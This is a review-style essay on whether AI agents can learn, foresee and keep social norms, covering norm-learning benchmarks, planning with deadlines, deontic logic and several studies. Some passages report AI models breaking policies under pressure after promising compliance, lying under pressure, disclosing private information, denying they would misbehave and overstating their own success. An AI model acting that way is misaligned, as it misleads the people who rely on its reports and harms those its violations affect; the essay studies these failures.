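| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
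| Best human result per norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

When GPT-5.6 Sol knew the norm, its joint success in the café rose from 44.0% to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm rather than being unable to follow it. The increase was largest for queues, from 20.8% to 91.7%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost only a few points in new layouts, which suggests that when they succeeded, they had learned something more general than a safe path through the café. Four smaller open-weight models never exceeded 4.0%.

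The human row reports the best result on each norm, not the average. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, so about four people tried each one. The test was meant to check that people could solve the tasks. If each person independently had a 41% chance of mastering a norm, at least one of four people would master it 88% of the time (1 − 0.59⁴ ≈ 0.88). The human figure is therefore compatible with a typical person doing worse than Claude Opus 5.

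Stronger models have come out since this experiment, but no scores for them seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The figures are best read as describing only the three models tested, and the comparison between kinds of evidence may outlast the scores.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

To see what the models learned from, *NormGym* tracked how close their stated beliefs were to the true norm. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the beliefs from 1 to 7, and human raters agreed with about 70% of the scores they checked. The beliefs improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after it saw someone else commit one, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. The stronger models made most of their progress in the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though they kept breaking the norm and receiving penalties. Human participants, by contrast, mainly said they had relied on watching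 others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that nobody may move within six squares of an agent from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves, and none of the moves got a red cross. Every violation in this world gets a cross, so the first of these moves was enough to refute the conclusion. Even the Bayesian learner that allowed for unnoticed violations would have divided the odds of such a rule by about 50 after each move. GPT-5.6 Sol changed this conclusion only at step 96, when it received a penalty itself.

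The contrast between kinds of evidence is probably real but may be smaller than it looks. A newcomer that tries to obey its current belief is most likely to be penalised when that belief is wrong, so its own violations are more informative than a neighbour's compliance. An ideal learner would also revise its beliefs more after them. The prompts also present the evidence unequally. The model's memory records in words each recent step on which the newcomer was penalised, and up to five older ones. Other agents' penalties appear only as crosses in the current picture, and the model loses them at the next step unless it has mentioned them in its reasoning or stated belief.

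Neither point excuses the model's handling of the 173 moves. About three of them happened at every step. The model had the current picture and everyone's previous positions, which was all it needed to detect that one had gone unpunished.

Training a model on the task helped only a little. The experimenters trained a small model (four billion parameters) on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, which came from the same families. The best training combined choosing permissible actions with judging whether another agent's move broke the norm. It raised joint success from 0% to 13.7% (seven of 51 episodes). Training on judgment alone raised the model's accuracy at judging moves from 53.4% to 79.9% but left joint success at 0%. After every form of training, the model's beliefs still barely changed when it watched other agents. It is not known whether a larger model would gain more from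 the same training.

### Silence as a sanction

A red cross is about as clear as a sanction can be, because it is public, appears immediately after the offence, and never appears by mistake. The norms in *NormGym* also stay fixed, and the neighbours follow scripts. The prompt tells the newcomer that a social norm may apply and that its job is to infer it, which is the kind of hint that raised Claude Fable 5's score by 34 points in group chats. Outside the laboratory, a guest who kept his shoes on may learn of his offence only when he isn't invited back, and even then he may mistake the reason.

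Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, studied this less informative kind of sanction. A newcomer and two established agents discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. The established agents follow one of 48 silly rules, such as including a star emoji, beginning every message with the invented word "gramblix", or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". If the newcomer's message follows the rule, the others share their answers and reasoning. If it doesn't, they reply only "No response." The newcomer mostly watches at first and gradually participates more over 50 questions.

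A newcomer with only a memory of its last ten discussions hardly ever learned the rule, even when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet. Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", a separate step in which a language model edits the newcomer's message to fit the community. The simplest version gives the model past conversations and asks it to match their patterns. Other versions ask it to state the rule first, to compare accepted messages with ignored ones, or to reason about what each established agent believes. With these modules, the newcomer followed the norms far more often. Its average success rate was 61% on rules that required inserting a symbol or fixed phrase, but 17% on rules that required an exact number of occurrences. Some of that difference probably reflects trouble with counting rather than with inferring the rule.

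Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory alone is not enough and that an agent needs a component dedicated to norms. But, as in the group chats, part of the difference may come from telling the model what to look for. The newcomer with only a memory was instructed to restore the discussion if others stopped engaging, but not told that a rule might be the reason. The modules were instructed to find the community's rule or to copy its way of writing. The failure still matters, because a person who meets with silence also has to suspect that a rule exists before looking for it, but a better prompt might partly fix it.

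### Telling a norm from a habit

An agent could pass many of these tests by copying everything its neighbours do. *NormGym* tested for this by taking eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and giving all the neighbours an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every step or always using the same exit. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its perfect score on six norms and did worse on two that banned a particular door. On one of those two, it thought the pauses showed rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the ban on the door.

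Wynn and colleagues got a much less favourable result. They gave individual members of the community habits that had no effect on whether others would talk to them. The better a newcomer followed the true norm, the more of these habits it also copied, and many versions of the newcomer copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. In one case the only rule was to include a lightning bolt, but the module's description of the rule also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

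Copying an unnecessary habit can be a sensible precaution when it has no downside. A newcomer that adds both the lightning bolt and the star gets its answers, and dropping the star would risk another silence. But the newcomer had evidence that the star was optional, because the established agents had individual habits and still answered one another. Wynn and colleagues also compare the models with preschool children, who copy unnecessary actions less when copying has a downside. To test whether the models do the same, they limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave its neighbours habits that used many words, such as opening with a sonnet. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model they used in the modules, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half. They take this as a sign that the newcomer kept copying. That is plausible, though a transcript full of sonnets may also make a small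 rule harder to find.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. *NormGym* tested a stronger model, with unmistakable sanctions, on norms it had already mastered. Its score also doesn't capture all copying, because a newcomer that needlessly paused after every step could still finish its task without a violation. The models' written beliefs did contain many unnecessary rules. For example, 43% of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs were neither part of the true norm nor implied by it. Under one queueing norm, it described the queue correctly but added a required exit route and several off-limits areas. The Bayesian learner beside the river similarly picked up false norms.

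### Norms that AI agents might form themselves

These experiments test whether a model can join a community whose rules someone else has set. *In Search of Machine Normativity* criticizes a broader class of research that tests language models for human abilities, such as working out what others believe, spotting norm violations or conforming to a majority. Groups of AI agents might maintain norms by quite different means, which tests for human psychology would miss.

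The paper therefore proposes three tests for whether a group's behaviour is a norm. The behaviour must become more uniform across the group. That uniformity must depend, or have once depended, on the members' power to reward or punish one another, which an experimenter can check by removing that power. And the group must be able to settle on a different behaviour when run again under similar conditions. In one experiment the paper discusses, 24 language-model agents met in pairs and gained points for choosing the same name from a list of ten. The group always converged, but on different names in different runs, so the result counts as a norm. In a follow-up study, every group above a certain size that reached agreement chose the same word. The paper does not count that as a norm, because the models' shared preferences had fixed the outcome.

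By these standards the café has no norm. Its scripted customers would keep using the left door if the red crosses disappeared, and running the same script again would never produce a different rule. This is a good reason not to use *NormGym* to study how norms arise among AI agents, but a weak objection to using it to test learning, because a newcomer faces the same problem wherever the rule came from. An agent that works in a hospital or a household must also learn human norms, whatever norms it might develop with other machines. The tests of arbitrary rules don't require human psychology either, since they score the agent's actions, not its reasoning.

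A more directly relevant complaint in the same paper is that experimenters usually tell the agents what is at stake. The café prompt, for example, specifies a loss of 20 points for each violation. An agent negotiating with a supplier gets no score for the supplier's annoyance, so whether it treats the annoyance as a reason to change depends on its training and on vague instructions such as "get a good deal". The paper recommends comparing behaviour with and without a stated payoff. It also recommends measuring actions instead of words, because a language model may apologise when rebuked and promise to improve, then do the same thing again.

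## Predicting whether a norm will be kept

Keeping a norm over time draws on at least four abilities, and an agent may have some of them without the others. For example, an agent that apologises for a violation and then repeats it can recognise violations, but only afterwards. Suppose a household has a norm of quiet during phone calls. A cleaning robot classifies a past act as a violation when it finds in its log that it vacuumed during a call at two o'clock. It foresees a violation when it works out that cleaning the hall at two tomorrow would overlap with the owner's daily call. It predicts its own choices when it estimates whether it will stop if the phone rings when half the hall is still dirty. It predicts other people's compliance when it estimates whether the children will keep quiet too.

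Classifying a past act is usually the easiest of these, because the outcome is already on record. Even so, an agent that classifies well may behave badly. *Privacy in Action* (2025) notes that language models often recognise that information is private and then disclose it anyway in what they write. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates some of these abilities by asking a model whether reporting someone is right, whether people do report, and whether the model itself would. The last answer is only a stated intention, and checking it requires observing how the model acts.

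### What foresight requires

To predict a violation, an agent needs the right norm, a model of how its environment responds to its actions, a record of any history the norm depends on, and an accurate expectation of what it will do later. Any one of these can be wrong even if the others are correct.

A robot that thinks the rule of quiet covers only the landline will make wrong predictions about video calls, even if it understands everything else. In *NormGym*, telling GPT-5.6 Sol the hidden norm roughly doubled its success. A robot with the right norm may still not know that its motor takes a minute to wind down. A robot that has lost the record of borrowing a drill has no reason to expect a violation on Sunday, when the drill is due back. An agent's mistakes about its own later behaviour are harder to spot, because a plan that contains them can still look sensible.

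### Looking several steps ahead

An agent can compare plans by their expected violation cost, which is the average discounted violation cost over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the robot is about to spend three steps cleaning a carpet. At each step, if no call has begun, there is a 10% chance that one begins, and any call will outlast the cleaning.

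One plan uses a deep-cleaning cycle that the robot cannot interrupt. The probability that a call is in progress is 0.1 at the first step, 0.19 at the second and 0.271 at the third, so the expected violation cost is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9² × 0.19 + 0.9³ × 0.271 ≈ 0.44.

The other plan uses the ordinary setting and stops as soon as the robot hears a call, so a call causes only one noisy step. The probability that a call begins at each of the three steps is 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081, which gives

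0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9² × 0.09 + 0.9³ × 0.081 ≈ 0.22.

A robot that looked only one step ahead would calculate 0.09 for both plans and have no reason to prefer either. Language-model agents that plan ahead may also stop at one step. In *Social World Models* (2025), one model proposes an action, another predicts the next social situation, including how other people might interpret the action, and the agent then revises its choice. The experiments used only one step of look-ahead, partly to keep errors from accumulating. Even if each predicted step is right 95% of the time, a ten-step forecast will be entirely right only about 60% of the time.

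The figure of 0.22 also assumes that the robot will stop. If it hears the phone, decides that it has nearly finished and carries on, the true expected cost is 0.44, twice what it predicted. Its only mistake would be about its own behaviour, not about the norm, the carpet or the phone. The recursive formula that Kasenberg and Scheutz use has the same problem. It averages over the actions of a given policy, so its forecast is for an agent that follows that policy and may be badly wrong for one that departs from it under pressure.

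### When a violation becomes unavoidable

Some actions break no norm but leave the agent unable to keep one. Suppose the cleaning robot must be back in its dock by noon. The dock is four moves away, each move uses one unit of battery, and the robot has five units left. If it sets off now, it arrives with one unit to spare. If it first vacuums one more patch of floor, which uses two units, it will run out of power one move short of the dock. The violation happens at noon, but vacuuming the patch, perhaps an hour earlier, made it unavoidable. A monitor that only checked whether each action broke a norm would not have flagged the vacuuming.

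Kasenberg and Scheutz give a way to identify such states. Their simulated robot can do nothing once it has used up its battery or its capacity to sustain damage. For every combination of situation and memory setting in the product MDP, they can calculate the highest probability with which any policy would keep the norm from there on. This equals the best available chance of reaching a set of states in which the robot can remain forever while keeping the norm. Where the probability is zero, a violation is unavoidable. Where it lies between zero and one, the robot needs luck as well as good planning. (The probability of keeping every norm at once may be zero from the start, in which case the agent has to choose which one to break.)

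*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car that begins to overtake as it approaches a traffic sign beyond which overtaking is forbidden. Every manoeuvre its planner evaluates is legal within the planning horizon, which is how far ahead the planner checks. By the time the sign comes within the horizon, the car can no longer feasibly comply. A predictive planner stops attempting to overtake well before the sign. A longer horizon would also work here, but it would require more computation and more guesses about other vehicles, and a later constraint could still lie just beyond it.

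### Small risks over many steps

Most plans don't make a violation certain. They carry a small risk at each step, and people and machines can both underestimate how quickly such risks add up. Suppose a robot carrying drinks through a party has a 2% chance of bumping into someone at each step. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least one collision in 50 steps is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

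A robot that estimates the risk of bumping into somebody at 0.2% per step will predict a risk of 1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 9.5% over 50 steps. It may well accept the job on that basis, although the actual risk is above 50%.

A robot corrects this mistake slowly through experience. If its true risk of collision is 2% per step, it still has a 36% chance of getting through 50 steps without one, and it may take that success as proof of skill. It would need about 150 steps without a collision to rule out a 2% risk with 95% confidence, and about 1,500 to rule out anything above 0.2%.

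The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same at every step. If half of all parties are so empty that a collision is impossible and the other half carry a risk of 4% per step, the average is still 2%, but the chance of a collision at a randomly chosen party falls to about 44%. Risk can also depend on what the agent has already done. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), language models acted as guards that released permitted items from a queue and held back restricted ones. The experimenters compared queues that differed in one earlier item, which was either ordinary or a permitted look-alike of the restricted item. When a guard had correctly released the look-alike, it was more likely to release the restricted item too. With queues of two items, this happened in every model tested.

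A developer who tested such a guard on one item at a time would therefore underestimate its risk over a whole shift. A fairly simple fix, writing each item's status wherever the item appeared, removed at least 87% of the effect in every model. But someone must already have worked out the status, which is much of the guard's job.

### Duties with deadlines

Obligations with deadlines are especially hard to plan for, because the agent may need to prepare for a duty that does not yet apply. The agents beside the river in Oldenburg and Tan's simulation don't prepare. Each one normally plans to collect apples while respecting prohibitions, and ignores the burden that obligations may later impose. When something triggers an obligation, the agent switches to a second planning mode, in which its goal is to fulfill that obligation.

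Suppose a cleaner is 25 steps from the river when the dirt passes 30%, which triggers a duty to clean the river within 20 steps. The cleaner can no longer meet the deadline. Its mistake was wandering so far away while the dirt was at 29%, but the planner could not take this into account because it gave the duty no weight until the dirt passed 30%.

The obligation mode has its own weaknesses. Agents fulfil obligations in the order they arise, so an agent may spend 20 steps on an obligation due in 30 and miss another due in five, even if the reverse order would have met both deadlines. The reward in this mode covers the cost of actions, the cost of breaking prohibitions and the achievement of the goal, but not the deadline. The agent therefore looks for the lowest-cost way to fulfil the obligation without checking whether it will finish in time.

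Oldenburg and Tan had a good reason to simplify. A product MDP could include a countdown for each duty, but a duty with a 20-step deadline needs 21 memory settings, one for each number of steps remaining and one for when the duty does not apply. Five such duties would have 21⁵, or about four million, combinations of settings for every physical situation. A remedy that needs less computation might be to forbid cleaners to go more than 20 steps from the river when it is nearly 30% dirty. This turns preparation for the duty into a prohibition, and agents already obey prohibitions in their normal mode, but somebody has to think of a suitable prohibition for each duty.

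### Learning a task without breaking its norms

An ordinary reinforcement learner discovers norm violations by committing them. Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by restricting the learner to actions it has seen norm-abiding agents take. In each state, the learner treats an action as obligatory if it is the only one the demonstrators took, as permitted if it is one of several they took, and as forbidden if they never took it. The learner then practises the task within these limits, and has to choose only in states with more than one permitted action.

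Scheutz and Little tested the method in a simulated supermarket with norms against shoplifting, collisions, abandoning one's cart and blocking the exit, among others. In the first task, the learner had to reach the shopping baskets from anywhere in the shop. After 1,000 demonstrations, it had a single obligatory action for 278 of the 349 positions that mattered. It completed the task nearly every time from the start of training, whereas an unrestricted learner, which could try any action, needed about 1,500 episodes to do well. On a full shopping trip, the unrestricted learner sometimes committed more than 50 violations in one early episode. Scheutz and Little report that their own learner commits none during or after training.

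The comparison leaves out the demonstrators' training. They were software agents that had learned by trial and error, with a penalty for each violation, so they still had to break the norms before learning to keep them. The omission would matter less if people gave the demonstrations.

The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions. All the demonstrators must follow the norms, since a single shoplifter would make leaving without paying look permissible. The environment must also be deterministic, so that every action has its intended result. If each step had a 2% chance of putting the learner somewhere no demonstrator had been, this would happen at least once in 50 steps with a probability of 64%. Every action there counts as forbidden, and the learner has learned no way back. Scheutz and Little acknowledge this as the main limitation. The rule that unobserved actions are forbidden is also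 much too strict as an account of the norms.

Even in a deterministic shop, the guarantee may fail for norms that depend on time. The shop forbids standing near the exit for too long. Suppose one demonstrator steps between two adjacent squares near the exit, and another makes the opposite move. The learner is then permitted both moves, so while exploring it could go back and forth until it had blocked the exit. Restricting the learner to observed actions can replace predicting violations only if the state records everything the norms depend on.

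Scheutz and Little also extract more general obligations by comparing journeys. The learner inferred from two shopping trips that a shopper must get a basket, put items in it, pay and leave. Scheutz and Little suggest that a learner in an unfamiliar state could use such obligations as a guide or consult a large model with general knowledge of such tasks.

### Noticing the norm while planning

A large model can help only if it notices which norms apply. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since succeeded by stronger models. Each model planned the actions of a simulated household agent from a first-person picture and an ordinary instruction, such as to mop the floor or go to a bin across the road. In each of the 550 scenarios, which covered 11 types of task, the agent could reach the goal with or without breaking a norm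 that the instruction did not mention.

Without guidance, the agents reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but kept the norm in only 24.7%, and did both in 20.3%. The most common outcome, in 779 of 1,650 trials, was reaching the goal but breaking the norm. Zhao and colleagues then repeated the scenarios with a general reminder, such as to follow traffic rules, and with the specific rule, such as to use the crosswalk. A separate classifier assigned each failure to one of four causes. The table shows the two causes that changed most, and all figures are percentages of trials.

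| Guidance | Norm kept | Norm kept and goal reached | Failed to infer the norm | Gave up norm or goal for the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 20.3 | 47.3 | 6.8 |
| General reminder | 43.9 | 34.5 | 32.8 | 18.0 |
| Specific rule | 63.8 | 50.6 | 12.5 | 21.9 |

The other failures came from misperceiving the scene or failing to turn a norm into the right actions. As the models overlooked fewer norms, more of the remaining failures involved keeping the norm at the expense of the goal, or the reverse. For instance, when the agent had to ask for directions, the rule against interrupting people raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials that also reached the goal fell from 56.0% to 42.7%.

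The agents did worst on duties that their own plans created. Without guidance, no agent put the mop back after cleaning the floor or washed the plate after eating, although they reached the immediate goal in more than 60% of these trials. Much as with Oldenburg and Tan's planner, the duty did not yet apply when the agent began. The scoring was slightly harsh, because a trial ended when the model judged its task complete, and a person might reasonably put the mop away a little later. But even when the instructions stated the rule, the agents returned the mop only half the time.

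Zhao and colleagues argue that the models' main difficulty was identifying which parts of a scene mattered. Describing the relevant facts in words raised Gemini 3 Pro's compliance from 21.6% to 67.1%, whereas supplying five general norms from a large database raised it only to 24.5%. The contrast is informative, but someone who knew the norm wrote the descriptions, and some nearly stated it. For example, the one about a friend's bedroom included the words "You need to consider whether you should enter". Zhao and colleagues also did not check separately whether the five retrieved norms were relevant.

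The failures in crossing the road may be of a different kind. Telling the models to use the crosswalk barely raised compliance, from 37.3% to 38.7%. This may be because the models gave high-level commands, such as to move to an object, and could not predict what route the simulator would take. If so, they had the norm but lacked an adequate model of the effects of their actions.

### Predicting one's own conduct

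*NormAct* did not ask the models to predict violations, so some might have correctly predicted that they would leave the mop out. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) did ask for such predictions, from 12 models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. It used nine tests of behaviour, such as whether a model lies under pressure, breaks a policy while acting as an agent, or abandons a correct answer when someone objects. Each test measured how often the model misbehaved under various conditions. The model then predicted these rates, and Blandfort and Pawar calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, where 1 means perfect agreement in pattern and 0 means none.

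When the models had only a description of each situation, their predictions of their own behavior had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35. Other models' actual behavior was the best predictor, at 0.53. The models' knowledge of their own conduct therefore seems to have been mostly general knowledge about AI systems.

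The models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Some denied that they would misbehave under any condition. A constant answer of 0% counts as a correlation of zero, so part of the poor result reflects denial rather than a wrong idea of which situations are risky, though the difference hardly matters to anyone relying on the forecast.

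The tests of policy violations are the closest to this problem. Models differed widely on these tests, so self-knowledge could have helped considerably, yet the correlations from a description alone were 0.01 and 0.08. Showing models the opening of the task raised the correlations only to 0.11 and 0.22. This may be partly because it is hard to forecast a long interaction from its start. On four simpler tests, leading models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were not detectably better at describing themselves than smaller models, though the uncertainty was too large to rule out a modest improvement.

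A promise to comply may be no more informative than a forecast. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models expressed a strong commitment to a policy in every run, then broke it under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Because the promise was always the same, it could not help predict which runs would violate the policy. A more specific question about the policy might have done better, but the experimenters didn't try one. At these rates, the chance of at least one violation in 50 independent runs is 77% to 96%. In a more serious example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a model that, in replays, often took an action it called harmful when asked separately.

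An agent must also judge whether it will succeed in meeting its obligations. An agent that promises a report by Friday can break its promise, however sincerely it tries, if it overestimates its ability. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident about its chances of succeeding at a task, and that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so their poor decisions came mainly from poor estimates. A model can still be overconfident after finishing the work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model estimated a success rate of 77% after completing its attempts, when the true rate was 22%.

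A record of past conduct is a better basis for prediction. When Blandfort and Pawar showed the models their own measured behaviour under other conditions, the correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.19. A separate model given the same record reached 0.28, so the useful information came from the record rather than from any private access the model had to itself. Training a model on its own record also improved some of its predictions, but it changed the model's behaviour too, so the predictions partly described how the model had behaved before training. This suggests using how often the cleaning robot has stopped for phone calls to estimate the chance that it will do so again, preferably with a separate system making the estimate.

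### Predicting whether others will comply

An agent's own compliance often depends on other people's. A driver pulling out of a side road has to judge whether others will yield, because too much trust can cause a collision and too little can leave the driver stuck. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) identifies two uses of traffic rules in forecasting. A self-driving car can assume that others will obey, which leaves far fewer possibilities to consider. At a "no U-turn" sign, for example, it can treat a U-turn as very unlikely. It can also try to predict who will disobey and drive more defensively around them.

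*Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) combines the two in a model of human drivers. The simulated driver generates many possible futures for each nearby vehicle by randomly varying how the vehicle is controlled. It then uses norms, such as staying in lane and yielding the right of way, to narrow these futures down. It relies on a norm only to the extent that the other vehicle is currently complying with it. Once the other vehicle breaks the norm, the simulated driver stops using that norm and considers a much wider range of movements.

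This is a sensible way to treat strangers, because people usually keep to their lanes and there is good reason to doubt that a car that has crossed the line will behave normally. But trust falls only after the violation has begun, so the simulated driver detects the violation rather than predicting it. The modellers also supplied only the norms relevant to each scenario, so the driver did not have to work out which ones applied.

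An observer can sometimes predict a violation earlier, because other people can also reach states from which a violation is unavoidable. A car travelling at 50 km/h with 8 metres left before a stop line would have to brake at about 12 metres per second squared, which is harder than ordinary tyres allow. An observer can predict that the car will cross the line before it has broken the rule. If the driver could still stop, the observer has to rely on less certain evidence, such as whether the car has begun to slow down.

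*Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) lets the strength of the assumption vary. Its system, TraCS, adds explicit traffic rules to an existing model that forecasts movement, and a learned confidence rating determines how strongly the rules alter the forecast. The rating is meant to limit forecasting errors when a road user ignores the rules or the system has been given a wrong rule. These two cases call for different responses, though. A car should be cautious around a single cyclist who runs a red light, but if every cyclist does so, the car's rule probably doesn't match the local norm.

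## Conflicting obligations in ethics and deontic logic

An agent may correctly predict that every available plan will break some norm. Philosophers and logicians studied this problem long before anyone tried to build such an agent. Conflicts between obligations seem common in everyday life, but the standard principles of deontic logic (the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition) imply that they cannot occur.

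### What counts as a conflict

Kasenberg and Scheutz take their definition of a norm conflict from the logician Lou Goble's *Normative conflicts and the logic of 'ought'* (2009). There is a conflict between p and q if p is obligatory, q is obligatory, and p and q are not possible together:

Conflict(p, q) ↔ Op ∧ Oq ∧ ¬◇(p ∧ q).

Here O means "it is obligatory that", ◇ means "it is possible that", ∧ means "and", and ↔ means "if and only if". In a later handbook chapter, Goble gives the example of Ada, who has promised to take her son to the circus on Friday afternoon but also ought to attend a committee meeting then. She can do either but not both. Three or more obligations can also conflict even when no two of them do. For example, a robot that ought to clean three rooms by six but has only enough battery for any two can meet each pair of obligations but not all three.

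Ada's conflict comes from circumstances, since on most Fridays she could both keep her promises and attend her meetings. If a household told its robot to announce every visitor and also never to announce visitors, the conflict would be one of principle, because the robot would break a rule whenever anyone came to the door. The household should rewrite those rules, but rewriting may not help with conflicts of circumstance, which even a single sound principle can produce. The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus (1980) imagined a rescuer who can save either of two twins from death but not both. She argued that such cases do not show a moral code to be inconsistent, because one could obey all of it in other circumstances. Neufeld (2023) draws a related distinction in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In a direct conflict, norms require and forbid the same action, such as speeding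 with a dying child in the car. In an indirect conflict, they require different actions that happen to be incompatible, such as being at work and at one's mother's birthday party.

A norm conflict is a clash between obligations, not between an obligation and a wish. If Ada would rather go to the beach than to the meeting, she has only one obligation. A robot's task is harder to classify. If the owner has told the robot to clean the hall, it arguably has an obligation to the owner to clean it, as well as an obligation to be quiet for whoever is on the phone.

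The definition also depends on what "possible" means. Goble allows any reading from logical consistency to what the agent is actually able to do, but on each reading something is either possible or not. A robot usually has only a probability that it can keep both norms. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a phone call will end in time for the robot to vacuum before guests arrive. Keeping both norms is possible, so by the definition there is no conflict, although the robot will probably have to break one.

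### How one conflict makes everything obligatory

Suppose a robot ought to vacuum the hall at two o'clock (p) and ought to be silent then (q), but it cannot vacuum silently. A few principles that seem plausible then lead to an absurd conclusion.

1. The robot ought to vacuum, and it ought to be silent: Op and Oq.
2. If one ought to do each of two things, one ought to do both. So O(p ∧ q). This principle is called aggregation.
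3. Doing both is impossible, and in classical logic the impossible entails anything. So p ∧ q entails r, where r is any statement at all.
4. Whatever an obligatory thing entails is itself obligatory. So Or. This principle is called inheritance.

If r is "the robot floods the kitchen", then the robot ought to flood the kitchen. Since r could equally be "the robot does not flood the kitchen", the robot also ought not to flood it. Logicians call this normative or deontic explosion. A single scheduling conflict would leave an agent that reasoned this way with no guidance about what to do.

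The third step has a short proof. Suppose that the robot both vacuums and does not vacuum. Since it vacuums, it is true that it vacuums or floods the kitchen. But it does not vacuum, so it floods the kitchen.

Standard deontic logic also contains the principle that "ought" implies "can". By step 2 the robot ought to do both, so it must be able to do both, which contradicts the assumption that it cannot. A second contradiction follows without aggregation. Vacuuming entails making noise, so by inheritance the robot ought to make noise. But it also ought to be silent, and in standard deontic logic nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden. Anyone who thinks conflicts are real must therefore reject at least one premise of each argument and also find a way to stop the explosion.

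### What each remedy costs

In 1962, E. J. Lemmon proposed giving up "ought implies can". As Goble explains, this also means giving up the principle that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. Ada's situation then involves no contradiction, but everything still becomes obligatory for her, because the four steps use neither principle.

Bernard Williams (1965), and later Marcus, gave up aggregation instead. On this view Ada ought to go to the circus and ought to go to the meeting, but it is false that she ought to do both. This stops the explosion and preserves "ought implies can", although something may still be both obligatory and forbidden. But it also blocks some good reasoning. In an example from John Horty, the law requires Smith to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and his conscience forbids him to fight. It seems to follow that he ought to perform alternative service,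 but that conclusion requires combining the two obligations. Treating "ought by law" and "ought by conscience" as separate notions has the same drawback, because neither the law alone nor Smith's conscience alone requires alternative service.

Goble shows that the obvious compromise, combining obligations only when they are compatible, fails too. Suppose that the robot ought to vacuum and ought not to vacuum. By inheritance, it ought to vacuum or flood the kitchen, and it ought to refrain from vacuuming or flood the kitchen. These two obligations are compatible, because flooding the kitchen satisfies both. It is also the only way to satisfy both, so combining them makes flooding the kitchen obligatory. In the same way, anything possible becomes obligatory.

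Leendert van der Torre and Yao-Hua Tan (2000) blocked this argument by requiring that one first combine compatible obligations and only then derive what they entail. This order still allows Smith's inference but rules out others. Suppose one owner tells the robot to vacuum the hall and to sweep or mop the kitchen, and another tells it not to vacuum the hall and not to mop the kitchen. They disagree only about the hall, so the robot should presumably sweep the kitchen. But it can't combine the two full instructions, because they are incompatible, and once it has derived the parts about the kitchen, the required order no longer lets it combine them.

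Few logicians give up inheritance entirely in response to conflicts. Without it, someone who ought to tell a joke and sing a song might have no obligation to tell a joke. Goble tried limiting inheritance to conflict-free obligations in the 2009 paper and others, but admits in the handbook chapter to having been "more optimistic then than now" about this approach. The approach allows no conclusions from the undisputed part of a disputed instruction, so it too fails to yield an obligation to sweep the kitchen.

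Graham Priest and others reject the principle that the impossible entails anything. They must therefore reject a step in its proof, usually the one that infers one of two alternatives by ruling out the other. Smith reasons this way about his national service, so they need another way to justify his conclusion, such as an extra premise that his duty not to fight involves no contradiction.

None of these remedies determines which obligation an agent should break. Goble deliberately sets aside that question and ways of escaping a conflict, such as Ada's resigning from the committee. This is reasonable in a study of what follows from a conflict at a single moment, but an agent that acts over time can often do better by changing its circumstances, for instance by warning the household at noon that the hall won't be clean by two. Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid choosing between logics by assigning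 a penalty to each violation and directly computing which norms the agent can best obey.

### Duties that outweigh other duties

In 1930 the philosopher W. D. Ross described a person who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could instead help the victims of a serious accident. Ross held that the promise and the victims' need each create a "prima facie" duty. All things considered, the person ought to fulfil the weightier duty, which here is to help. A prima facie duty is a real duty despite its name, so the promise still matters when the duty to help outweighs it. Ross thought the person should feel some compunction and make it up to the friend.

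This suggests a way to keep the standard principles of deontic logic. Prima facie duties can conflict, but the principles apply only to what one ought to do all things considered. The approach works well when one duty clearly outweighs the other. It has more trouble with Marcus's twins, whose claims are equal, and with Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who was torn between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. The student's duties may be too different to compare. If one's final duty were always the prima facie duty that outweighs its rivals, the rescuer would have no final duty to save either twin and, as Goble remarks, might as well go home.

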